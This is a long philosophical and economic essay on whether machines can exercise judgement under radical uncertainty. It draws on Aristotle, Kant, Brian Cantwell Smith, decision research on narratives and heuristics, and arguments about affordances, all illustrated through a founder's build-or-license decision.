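Practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, is the ability to deliberate well about what to do. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle confines it to things that human action can bring about, since nobody deliberates about what cannot change. The founder needs it to decide whether moving into medicine would be good for her and her staff. Practical wisdom can involve calculation, since Aristotle says that the good deliberator aims at the best result "in accordance with calculation". But it also requires familiarity with particular cases. He observes that young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise, because they have not lived long enough to gain it. If he is right, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence of judgement in this sense. A language model has been trained on accounts of far more product launches than the founder will ever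 see, but it is unclear whether such training can replace the experience Aristotle had in mind.

For Immanuel Kant, judgement connects particular cases with general concepts. He first described it as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule one already has (Allison, *Kant's Theory of Taste*, 2001), and later called this determining judgement. The founder uses it when she decides whether a hospital that ordered two devices for a trial has "adopted" the product. In reflecting judgement, one starts with a particular case and looks for a concept that fits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* treats this as the more distinctive role. The founder needs it when "kitchen device" no longer describes what she sells and she has to come up with something like "storage for anything that spoils". Allison argues that every ordinary judgement about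 experience involves both. That seems true here, since deciding that the hospital counts as an adopter also changes what she means by adoption.

Knight's manufacturer also had to estimate how far to trust his first estimate. Suppose the founder puts the chance of adoption at 0.6, which on her original table favours building. She then remembers that only four of the last ten ventures she rated this highly succeeded. She might lower the figure to 0.4, at which licensing is worth 22 and building only 4. A program could keep such a record more accurately than she does. But the record is useful only if the present decision resembles the earlier ones, and deciding whether it does takes judgement in Kant's sense.

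### Prediction and payoffs

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define judgement more narrowly. They divide a decision into prediction, which is estimating the state of the world from available information, and judgement, which is working out what each action would be worth in each state. In the formula for expected utility, prediction supplies the probabilities p(S) and judgement supplies the utilities u(A, S). In their example from radiology, a machine gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. To choose between performing a biopsy and doing nothing, somebody must still work out how good or bad each option would be in each of these cases.

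Applying their model to the founder shows why a perfect prediction can be useless without judgement. Suppose licensing is worth 10 to her whatever happens. Her market is equally likely to be mainly hospitals or mainly kitchens. Building is worth either 100 or −60 in each market, but she has not yet worked out which. For each market separately, the chance that building is worth 100 is 0.4.

- With neither prediction nor judgement, she values building at 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4, so she licenses for 10.
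- If she can predict the market but has not worked out the payoffs, building is still worth 4 in either market. She licenses for 10, so the prediction has gained her nothing.
- If she works out the payoffs but can't predict the market, she finds that building is worth 100 in both markets (probability 0.16), in only one (0.48) or in neither (0.36). Building is worth 100 on average in the first case and 20 in the second, and she licenses in the third. Her expected gain is 0.16 × 100 + 0.48 × 20 + 0.36 × 10 = 29.2.
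- With both, she builds whenever it is worth 100 in the market she will face. Her expected gain is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46.

The same prediction is therefore worth 16.8 to a founder who has worked out her payoffs and nothing to one who has not. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement generally increase each other's value, as long as judgement is not too difficult.

Their model assumes that only people can judge. They considered this reasonable because, beyond simple experiments in closed settings, no AI system could work out how much people value different outcomes. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb described judgement as what people exercise when nobody can describe, and so code, the objective of a decision. On this definition, a payoff stops being a matter of judgement once a programmer writes it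 down, so we cannot use the definition to work out what machines can do. A program might also use the founder's past choices to predict how much she would value an outcome, and so do by prediction what the economists reserved for judgement. This would not work for outcomes on which she has no settled view, because there would be nothing yet to predict.

The economists have since changed their position. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given state, from opportunity judgement, which is noticing that there is something to start or improve. If a worker finds a further opportunity with probability γ each time, and each one is worth M, the whole process is worth

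V = γM / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.5 this is M, at 0.8 it is 4M, and at 0.9 it is 9M, so a small gain in noticing opportunities can have a large effect. They now write that generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgement. Their new model assumes this without testing it, whereas they previously assumed that only people judge. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) uses the same division between prediction and judgement and argues that evaluation is now becoming cheap as well, but cheap evaluations may still be bad.

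Someone can have one of these abilities and lack another. An accountant might classify every order correctly without noticing that hospitals have turned the device into a different product. The founder might notice this at once but be far too confident about the new market. Even if she knew exactly how far to trust her forecast, she would still have to decide how much she would mind giving up the kitchen market.

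The abilities also matter at different grades of uncertainty. Knight's second estimate helps with ambiguity. Payoff judgement needs a list of possibilities, because the founder can only value outcomes she has thought of. When the description of the problem is open, she needs reflecting judgement. A program that estimated her payoffs perfectly would therefore not show that it could judge under the more radical kinds of uncertainty.

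### The regress argument

The best-known argument that judgement cannot consist in following rules comes from Kant. Suppose the founder's rule is that a customer has adopted the device if they use it regularly. She then needs to know what counts as regular use, so she adds a rule that it means once a week. One hospital switches the device on every Monday, but only to test the alarm. She could add a rule about alarms, but she would have to apply that one too. Later writers use the same regress against machines:

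1. To apply a rule to a case, one has to recognise that the case falls under it.
2. A second rule could specify which cases fall under the first, but one would then have to apply the second rule.
3. If every application required a further rule, nobody could apply any rule. Some applications must therefore happen without a rule to govern them, and these take judgement.
4. Machines only follow rules.
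5. Machines therefore cannot judge.

Kant supplied only the first three steps. As Allison reports, he concluded that judgement is a "peculiar talent which can be practiced only, and cannot be taught". He made an exception for a few basic concepts, such as cause, because he thought philosophy could specify in advance what they apply to. The first three steps seem sound for ordinary concepts like "adoption", which the exception does not cover.

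Others have defended the fourth step. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote one of the first chatbots, denied in 1976 that "judgment" was the right word for what a computer does, since it reaches its decisions by "the application of logic only". In the same passage, quoted in *Judging Computation*, he added that such a process could have only one outcome. The political philosopher Innerarity (2023) argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* that algorithms can solve only problems that somebody has already defined for them. He thinks better technology will not change this, partly because computers work in zeros and ones and so must reduce everything to clear-cut categories. But the way a machine encodes information does not limit what the information can be about, and a novel stored as zeros and ones remains as ambiguous as it was on paper.

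Whether the fourth step is true depends on what "follow" means. A clerk follows a rule by reading it, understanding it and recognising that it applies. A processor does not follow rules in this sense. When it receives the instruction to add two numbers, the pattern of voltages opens some switches and closes others, which produces the sum. The processor does not have to recognise that this is a case for adding, so no regress starts.

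Step 4 could be defended as meaning only that the machine still behaves as its instructions specify, but then step 5 does not follow. The regress is a problem only for someone who has to interpret rules, and a thing can behave in accordance with a rule without interpreting it. A stone, for example, falls as the law of gravity specifies without having to work out whether the law applies to it.

A trained neural network makes the difference between judgement and calculation clearer. Agrawal and colleagues note that people easily recognise familiar faces but would struggle to explain how, and that machine learning avoids the need for an explanation by linking pictures to names. The network's instructions only specify which numbers to multiply and add, and contain no rule about what a particular person's face looks like. The network also acquires this ability through practice on examples rather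 than instruction, much as Kant thought people acquire judgement.

The same seems to be true of a brain. A neuron fires when its inputs push it past a threshold, without consulting a rule. If a complete description of a person's neurons counted as the rule she follows, people would also only follow rules, and the argument would prove that nobody can judge. If the description does not count because she never consults it, the network's arithmetic should not count either. A defender of the argument could reply that the network runs an algorithm and the brain does not. That may be true, since the Church-Turing thesis concerns only what a clerk can do by rote, but establishing it would take separate evidence about brains, which the regress does not provide.

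The argument therefore fails as it stands, but this does not show that machines judge, since a falling stone also avoids the regress without judging. A network that sorts enquiries as either "restaurant" or "household" has at most determining judgement, because it has to put the hospital under one of these labels even though neither fits.

A better objection is that judgements can be right or wrong, and that someone who judges can recognise this. If a faulty circuit makes a processor add two and two to get five, this is an error only because people built the processor to add. The processor does not recognise the answer as a mistake. The founder, by contrast, can realise that she was wrong to count the hospital that only tested the alarm, and that "adoption" was the wrong thing to count.

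### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, makes this kind of answerability central to his account. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he takes the word "reckoning" from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that reason is nothing but reckoning. Smith argues that older logic programs and neural networks both reckon, because they manipulate representations they receive as input. He adds in his book on the subject that people can interpret what such a system does as meaningful, but the system does not understand what its representations are about. Keer (2022) quotes this passage in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*.

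Smith calls dividing the world into objects, properties and relations "registering" it. The world does not come already divided, and people divide it partly according to their interests, culture and projects. Smith compares this to counting islands, where the total depends on how small an outcrop one calls an island. The founder registered her buyers as kitchens because she had planned to sell to kitchens. Smith thinks neural networks are much better at registering the world than the older programs, because they keep fine detail that those programs discarded. He says they are learning to register things on their own in some fields, such as game playing.

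In Smith's view, judgement also requires correcting one's way of registering the world when it does not fit the world itself. He says that if the cup of coffee in front of him seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, that the drink was not coffee or that there was an earthquake. Since impossible things do not happen, he would take the apparent leap as evidence of his own mistake and try to correct it. The mistake might be in what he thought he saw, or in his scheme of objects and properties, in which case he would have to replace the scheme.

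The founder is in a similar position when her sales program lists 400 hospitals under "kitchen equipment". She may first suspect a typing error, and only later realise that she has misunderstood her own product. It is hard to know which to suspect. A physicist of Newton's time who measured velocities near the speed of light would have had good reason to blame the instruments, but would have been wrong. Smith gives no rule for deciding whether to distrust the observation or the scheme. If the regress argument is right about people, no set of rules could settle every such choice.

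In another of Smith's examples, which Keer quotes, a computer is about to copy a file to a USB stick when a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file anyway. Smith thinks it cannot distinguish the particular stick from the description "what is in the drive". A programmer could make it check the serial number, but a serial number is one more description, and the trickster could copy that too. The trick would also work on a person, but when she found out, she would realise that her file was on a stranger's stick and that she needed to get it back.

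### What behaviour could test

This difference would show in behaviour, and so would several other parts of Smith's account:

| What Smith requires | What a test could look for |
|---|---|
| Registering the world | Whether the system sorts unlabelled cases into groups that prove useful |
| Refusing to accept an apparent impossibility | Whether it checks the instrument when a reading cannot be right |
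| Replacing a scheme that fails | Whether it proposes new categories when cases keep failing to fit the old ones |
| Telling a thing from its description | Whether it treats the file as undelivered when it learns of the swap |
| Acting appropriately to the circumstances | Whether it acts as experienced people would, where they agree |
| Understanding what its representations are about | No clear test |
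| Commitment to the world, including caring about it | No clear test |

In a 2021 review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Schrier denied that any existing algorithm could balk at an impossible input, even in principle. That goes too far, because a thermostat can reject a reading of 900 degrees if its maker has programmed a limit. This is balking, though it is far from questioning a scheme. A present-day language model that reads about a leaping cup can also suggest that somebody jostled the desk, but this is poor evidence of judgement because the model may have learned the answer from texts like Smith's. A more informative test would put an impossibility that nobody has written about into the middle of a long task, without drawing attention to it.

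The last two requirements are harder to test because Smith allows that a system may behave in ways we can interpret as meaningful and still only be reckoning. If no behaviour could count as evidence of understanding, no success by a machine could count against his view that present AI lacks judgement. Smith could answer that a system without understanding will eventually make a mistake that reveals this. But he would then have to accept that the longer a system avoids such mistakes in unfamiliar situations, the stronger the evidence that it understands.

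Smith's claim is also narrower than the regress argument's conclusion. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he says that nothing in AI "as currently conceived" comes close to what judgement requires. According to Schrier, Smith is sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and does not rule out artificial judgement in theory.

Keer finds it hard to tell when Smith is describing a specific mechanism and when he is only sketching what a future theory would have to explain. He also says that judgement is something like phronesis, involving wisdom, prudence and even virtue. But someone can register a situation accurately without being virtuous. A swindler can be excellent at telling a thing from its description and at noticing when a conceptual scheme no longer fits, because her work depends on both. If she lacks judgement, it is because of how she uses these abilities. So we can't conclude from a machine's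 bad ethical decision that it failed to register the situation.

Hauser, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, points out a further difficulty with deferring to the world: AI systems increasingly create parts of social reality, such as credit scores, so deferring to the world partly means deferring to their output. The founder faces a version of this problem without any AI, because she helps to create the market she is describing. She can check her scheme against her existing orders, but there is no finished market to check it against.

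### Which tasks need judgement

Smith fears that people will give reckoning systems tasks that need judgement, but critics object that he provides no way to tell which tasks these are. Intuition is a poor guide, because people tend to reclassify a task once a machine can do it. Eighteenth-century astronomers and mathematicians were admired for mental calculation with large numbers, which many people later regarded as mindless. Smith's standard for judgement is also demanding. Hauser asks what he would say about people who lack judgement, since racism and sexism existed in human minds long before they appeared in algorithms. If people often fall short too, requiring a human to make the decision is not enough.

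One proposal is that political decisions need judgement, while reckoning is enough for technical ones. It draws on a tradition that includes Hannah Arendt, for whom judging means imagining how a shared world looks from other people's points of view. Innerarity supports this division by arguing that politics begins when people have gathered the evidence, consulted the experts and done the calculations, and it is still unclear what to do.

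This is a good description of some decisions that we should not treat as calculations. A tax office can use a program to estimate which returns are fraudulent, but it must also decide how many honest people it may investigate to catch one cheat. That depends on what citizens owe one another, and better estimates will not settle it. In the economists' terms, the office needs payoff judgement on behalf of people who disagree about the payoffs.

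But this answer is too narrow as a general test. The founder's decision is hardly political, but she has to find a new description of her product and decide how far to trust her own forecast. Doctors also need judgement when a patient's symptoms fit no known disease. In these cases, as in Innerarity's, the calculation leaves something undecided, whether the categories, the reliability of the estimates or the value of the outcomes. That seems a better test than whether the decision is political. It applies to parts of a job rather than whole jobs, so a tax office could let a program rank the returns and let a legislature set the threshold.

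A task that once needed only reckoning can come to need judgement as circumstances change. Sorting the founder's orders was reckoning while they all came from kitchens, but it needed judgement once the first hospital wrote. Handling the first thousand orders without error would not show that a program could recognise the change.

Someone who cares more about results than definitions might ignore the distinction and give each task to whichever person or system makes fewer or less serious mistakes. This is sensible for credit card fraud, because the bank soon learns which payments were fraudulent. It is much harder for the founder, because if she licenses the device and the new market grows, she will not find out what would have happened if she had built it herself.

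## How people judge when probabilities are missing

People have always had to make decisions like the founder's, and many writers who doubt that machines can judge assume that people judge well. Psychologists and economists have studied how people make these decisions and how good the results are. Their findings show what a machine would have to do to match people.

### Asking what is going on

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King distinguish puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a solution that probabilities can help find. In a mystery, probabilities are not enough or do not apply. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2023) quotes one of Kay and King's cases, the invention of the wheel. Before the wheel existed, nobody could talk about the probability of its invention, because anyone who could identify that event would already have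 invented the wheel. Afterwards, its invention was no longer uncertain.

A trader with pack animals could still have bet that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. But like the founder's "none of the above" column, that bet could not have given the trader the idea of building a cart.

Kay and King think a decision-maker should begin by asking "What is going on here?" She answers with a reference narrative, a story about her situation and how she realistically expects it to develop. According to *Radical Uncertainty in Decision Theory*, Ciucci's lecture slides on the book, she then listens to the evidence, hears arguments for and against, and invites others to challenge the story before she decides. Kay and King call this reasoning abduction, which means looking for the best explanation of what one knows. The founder's reference narrative might be that she sells a kitchen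 device and sales are slow. If a colleague asks why so many of the orders come from hospitals, she has to explain those orders within that story or find a better one.

This advice is sensible, but it does not specify which story to accept or when to stop challenging it. Kay and King would not regard that as a fault, since they deny that any general theory of how best to make decisions exists. They also deny that machines can follow the advice: "Computers don't do narratives." That claim is now outdated, because a language model can write a reference narrative for the founder and list objections to it. Their other reason is that computers lack emotions, and people without emotions find it hard to make even trivial decisions.

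### From a story to a decision

Tuckett and Nikolic (2017) proposed an early version of conviction narrative theory in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, and Johnson and colleagues developed it. In this theory, narratives replace the probabilities in Savage's theory, and feelings replace expected utility. A narrative here is a mental representation that can include what causes what, the order of events, what the situation resembles, and what is good or bad in it.

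The founder would go through four steps:

1. **Explanation.** She looks for a story that accounts for her orders so far. Since she cannot compare the probabilities of rival stories, she relies on rules of thumb, such as preferring a simple story or one that covers more of the facts. She experiences a good fit as a feeling that the story is right.
2. **Simulation.** She runs the story forward to imagine what would happen if she built the device herself and what would happen if she licensed it. People usually imagine only one future for each option.
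3. **Evaluation.** She reacts emotionally to each imagined future. Excitement draws her towards building, and anxiety pushes her away from it.
4. **Commitment.** She acts, and her attachment to the story keeps her going while good arguments remain on the other side. Ideally she also notices when new evidence counts against it.

People get much of the material for their stories from others. The founder borrows stories from people in her trade and passes on parts of her own, so stories compete and change as they spread.

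The evidence comes partly from interviews with 52 experienced money managers in 2007 and 2011. About 90 per cent described an investment by telling a story about an exceptional opportunity, and about 88 per cent told a story that answered a doubt. One of them, who managed 35 billion dollars, bought a company's shares after bad news about its main supplier, because his team had investigated the problem and thought it less serious than others did. The shares rose by more than half within weeks. Johnson and colleagues accept that such interviews are not conclusive, since people may construct a story after deciding.

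Experiments show more directly how stories affect forecasts. In one, investors thought that one government policy had a 75 per cent chance and another 25 per cent. Their price forecasts changed a good deal when the experimenters changed the effect of the likelier policy, but not at all when they changed the effect of the other, so the investors had treated 75 per cent as certainty. In another experiment, participants expected a share to rise 4.3 per cent in two weeks if there was no news, rise 10.1 per cent after good news and fall 5.9 per cent after bad news, although the price they saw already reflected the news.

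These results support the claim that people think in stories, but they do so by revealing mistakes. The experimenters could detect a bias only in tasks with a standard answer, so the experiments do not test whether stories work well where no such answer exists. Johnson and colleagues argue that stories improve over time because people keep the useful ones. But they also say that stories spread when they are catchy and memorable, and a false story can be both. One of their examples is the popular belief in the 1930s that machines would produce more than anyone could consume, which they think may have made the Depression worse by causing fear.

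Commentators on the article argued that the theory would benefit from a richer formal model, and that decisions under uncertainty are messier than they seem. A richer model matters because the theory's definition of a narrative is so broad. A representation counts as a narrative if it contains information about causes, time, analogies or values and could incorporate the other kinds. Nearly any explanation meets this definition, so it is hard to name a decision that would count against the theory.

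### Persuading other people

The founder rarely decides alone, because she needs money and staff. Bhidé (2025), in *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, explains why facts may not be enough to persuade investors and recruits. People use imagination to fill gaps in the evidence and draw on different experiences, so they can disagree even if they are all honest, careful and equally well informed. For example, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients, they concluded that the bacteria probably caused the ulcers. Sceptics with the same findings thought the bacteria had infected people who were already ill.

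Bhidé calls the remedy imaginative discourse, in which people exchange pictures of what could happen, using analogies and invented details as well as facts. The founder may show investors a spreadsheet of sales for the next five years. Nobody believes the figures, but they make her plan more vivid. They also show whether she knows the details of her trade, such as how many calls a salesperson can make in a day. If the model is internally consistent, investors have some evidence that she could cope with problems neither she nor they foresee.

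Organisations limit this discourse through routines that set who takes part, what evidence they require and what happens if they cannot agree. Large companies demand objective evidence and consensus, which helps them coordinate complicated projects but leads them to reject ventures whose customers are very uncertain. Founders who use their own money can take on small ventures of this kind, and venture capitalists fall between the two. A large company might therefore turn the founder down and a venture capitalist might accept her, even if neither has misread the evidence.

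Bhidé's account covers only information that people know is missing, not "unknown unknowns", so it applies better to ambiguity than to unawareness. He also judges a story by its plausibility rather than its truth, as in a criminal trial, where a jury that acquits a guilty person for lack of evidence has not made a mistake. The founder needs a plausible story to raise money, but plausibility will not make hospitals buy the device. Most doctors found Marshall's explanation of ulcers preposterous, but he was right.

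### Simple rules in unstable worlds

Commentators on conviction narrative theory also distinguished narratives from heuristics, the rules of thumb that the founder could use to decide what information to look for, when to stop looking and what to choose. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple heuristics can beat optimisation when the world is unstable, because optimisation requires estimating many quantities from past data and a simple rule requires few or none.

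Gigerenzer's favourite example is the economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments from their average returns, how much each return varies, and how the returns move together. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* quotes Gigerenzer as reporting that Markowitz split his own retirement savings equally. The general rule is to put 1/N of the money into each of N investments. Markowitz wanted to avoid feeling stupid whether the stock market rose or fell, which is closer to minimising regret than to maximising expected utility.

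DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, a draft of a study they published in 2009, compared this rule with fourteen optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Each model estimated what it needed from a window of past months, typically 120, and the researchers then measured how its portfolio did on later returns that it had not used. They compared three things:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe interest rate divided by its variability;
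- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio;
- turnover, which is the amount of trading the model requires.

None of the fourteen models was consistently better than 1/N.

An example from the draft shows why. Two assets each have a true average return of 8 per cent and the same variability, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half of each. Now suppose that an investor overestimates the first average as 9 per cent. When two assets vary equally, Markowitz's method makes the weights proportional to

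9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

These add up to 0.17, and dividing each by that total gives weights of 635 per cent and −535 per cent. An error of one percentage point would lead the investor to borrow and sell more than five times her wealth in one asset to buy the other. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50.

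Other researchers dispute how general this result is. Kritzman, Page and Turkington, whom Collins discusses, blame the short windows of past data. In February 2009, for instance, the previous 60 months gave an average return of −5.66 per cent for American shares and about 3 per cent for bonds, and no sensible investor would have expected that to continue. When they used longer records, or even rough but plausible guesses, optimised portfolios did better than equal ones. But *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023 and found that, although more strategies beat 1/N on particular datasets than in the original study, none did so on every dataset and measure.

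Optimising with poor estimates can still be worse than not optimising. This finding supports Gigerenzer's claim only under ambiguity, since the investors had a complete list of assets. It does not show that people do better than machines, because a spreadsheet can also divide money equally among N assets. An investor uses judgement earlier, when she decides that the estimates are too poor to use and chooses what to count. With two bonds and three shares, she could divide her money into five parts or two, just as Keynes could count the British Isles as one place or several.

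### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with the forecasts of experts, mostly clinical psychologists. Both predicted outcomes such as success at college and whether offenders would reoffend. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the experts had. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes this work and a later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 of those studies, the experts did better in 8, and neither did better in 65.

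A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg helps to explain the pattern. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no knowledge the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from consistency, since people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

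This doesn't show that formulas would beat people at the founder's decision. Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs, including the right variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. The founder has none of these. Philip Tetlock's study of long-range political and economic forecasts comes closer to her situation. In it, highly educated specialists predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein don't blame the specialists, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

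### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite experiences of intuitive judgement. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He remained confident in his predictions even after reports from the training school showed that they were nearly worthless. Klein studied commanders of firefighting companies, who made good decisions under great pressure. They usually considered only one option, which came to mind because the fire resembled others they knew. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and looked for another only if that failed. This is much like the simulation step in conviction narrative theory, except that the commanders had more than ten years of experience with fires to draw on.

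Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions, and some can recognise an infection before blood tests detect it. People who pick individual shares do not meet the first condition.

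Feeling confident is no substitute for these conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. This is a serious problem for conviction narrative theory as an account of good judgement, because the theory's first step relies on the feeling that a story fits.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. The founder could make a similar mistake. If she is convinced that hospitals will never buy her device, she won't send anyone to visit them, and the low sales will seem to prove her right.

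Radical uncertainty largely removes both conditions. The founder has only one launch to learn from, and a possibility that has never occurred has left no cues for her to recognise. Experience may still help her notice that something is wrong, which Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real expertise, as when a doctor realises that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease and starts a deliberate search. But the founder can notice that her old description of the situation fails without knowing what should replace it.

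Both psychologists recommend Klein's "premortem", a practical way to challenge a reference narrative. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down why. This makes it easier to voice doubts that people suppress once an organisation has committed itself. But it can only bring out possibilities that somebody in the room can think of.

### Conviction, good judgement and the standard for machines

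Conviction is useful because a founder who waits for the evidence to settle the matter may lose her chance. But it helps her act whether or not her story is true. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this, and distinguish people who hold a story provisionally from those who ignore whatever conflicts with it. General Eisenhower's decision to invade Normandy is an example of the provisional approach, which is the better one. According to a review on Project Syndicate, he gave the order and then admitted he might be wrong by writing a memorandum that took full responsibility if the invasion failed.

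This distinction affects how we should compare people with machines. A critic might say that an AI agent cannot judge because it tells the founder a confident story that its evidence does not support, or because it cannot say how likely an unlisted event is. Both complaints may be correct, but people often tell unsupported stories too, and they can't say how likely unlisted events are either. If people don't meet a standard, a machine's failure to meet it cannot show that machines fall short of people. It might show that neither can judge, but few of these critics would accept that.

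The critic can reply that we should compare machines with the best human judgement, not the average. Researchers in Klein's tradition already use the best practitioners in a profession as their standard, and this seems right if the question is whether judgement under radical uncertainty is possible at all. One clear case is enough to show that people are capable of it, and the same would be true of machines. Marshall and Warren are good candidates for the human case, since they worked for years on an explanation that most experts dismissed.

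The best judges are hard to identify, though, when feedback is so scarce. Imagine 1,000 founders who each make five big decisions by tossing a coin, with an even chance of being right each time. About 31 of them will be right all five times, and they may look like geniuses. To tell skill from luck, we would have to examine how people reached their decisions, for example whether they noticed that a description no longer fitted the situation, took objections seriously and changed course for good reasons. We can look for the same things in a machine.

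The best human judge is also the wrong comparison for some purposes. If the founder is wondering whether to let an AI agent decide for her, she needs to know whether it would decide better than she would. It matters little that someone else would decide better than the agent, unless she can get that person's help.

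## Whether a program can find possibilities nobody listed

An AI agent might help the founder most by thinking of something she has missed, such as selling her kitchen device to hospitals before any hospital has written to her. The main argument that algorithms fail in principle under radical uncertainty is about unawareness. If it is right, no algorithm could think of such a possibility, including those nobody has written yet.

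### The engine block and the coconut

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base the argument on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what the surroundings offer a particular agent, for good or ill. For example, a step lets a person climb, and a locked door stops her from entering.

Their main example is an engine block. It is designed to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinder bores, or crack coconuts on one of its corners. People find such uses when they improvise. Someone with a leaking ceiling may wrap a cork in a waxy rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. She relies on a few physical properties of each object, which may have little to do with its normal purpose.

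The argument runs as follows:

1. What an object can be used for depends on the user's goals, abilities and circumstances.
2. These keep changing, so nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
3. One use cannot be deduced from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down papers does not tell anyone that it cracks coconuts.
4. An algorithm works by deduction within an ontology, a set of objects, properties and relations that somebody defined beforehand.
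5. An algorithm can therefore find a use only if the ontology already contains it or implies it.
6. Organisms find uses that nobody had defined beforehand.
7. Organisms can therefore do something that no algorithm can, and no algorithm can have truly general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues argue that this limit exists because algorithms cannot want anything. That claim needs its own defence, so we can first ask how much of the argument holds without it.

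### Testing the premises

The first premise seems right, as long as we separate uses from physical properties. The corner of an engine block would break a coconut whether or not anybody wanted to eat one. Somebody's goals matter only to whether we call this a use. A program that knew enough about weight and hardness would therefore have much of what it needed to find such uses, even if nobody had told it about any.

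This weakens the argument from premise 3. People do not deduce the coconut cracker from the paperweight either. They know that the block is heavy and has hard corners, and that hitting brittle things against hard corners breaks them. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find the new use if it had a list of the block's properties, a rule about breaking things and the fact that coconuts are breakable. They object that the use would then already have been in the ontology. But by that standard, a person who knows these general facts also discovers nothing when she cracks her first coconut on an engine block.

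A program could generate an object's uses even if, as is plausible, nobody can list them in advance. Given 10,000 names of objects and 1,000 verbs, a program that fills in every phrase of the form "use a … to … a …" produces 10,000 × 1,000 × 10,000, or 100 billion, phrases. One is "use an engine block to crack a coconut", although no programmer wrote that use down. Solomonoff's prior similarly includes every computable explanation.

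Roli and colleagues would call this mere recombination. They compare a program's world to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways that the makers fixed. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can cut and join the bricks however she likes, and nobody can say in advance what the pieces will be. However, a programmer can represent a brick as a block of tiny cells. With 100 cells along each side, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 ways to choose which cells to keep, and the programmer does not have to think of any of them. The space of shapes is still predefined, but so is the space of books, since every book is an arrangement of known characters, and the inventors of the alphabet did not have to think of the books.

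No program can generate certain sets. Turing's work shows, for example, that no program can list every program that runs forever without also listing some that halt. That result depends on an exact definition of the set, and Roli and colleagues have no comparable definition of uses. Even in Turing's example, a program can find endless members of the set that the program's author never thought of, such as programs with an obvious loop.

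This exposes a gap between premise 2 and the conclusion. Roli and colleagues compare their argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They add that people can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it had missed, though the process never ends. No person has found every use of an engine block, and this argument supports the claim that no single program covers them all either, but not the claim that no program ever finds a new one.

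### Fixed instructions and fixed concepts

Premise 4 is more important, because the argument works only if fixed instructions imply fixed concepts. They did in many older programs. A planning program of the kind Roli and colleagues describe receives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and it cannot consider an action that is not on the list. A neural network that learns from photographs receives only the brightness of each pixel. During training, parts of it may come to respond to wheels or faces, even if nobody has labelled the pictures. Training therefore changes what the network can distinguish without changing its instructions to multiply and add.

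Roli and colleagues answer that the designers still fix the ontology implicitly, because they choose the data and the function that measures success. This is true in the sense that a network that has seen only kitchens has little from which to form the concept of a hospital ward. But they stretch "predefined" to cover anything a system could learn from its inputs. Human anatomy also fixes, before birth, the kinds of signal the eye can send to the brain, but that doesn't mean the retina already contains the concept of an engine block.

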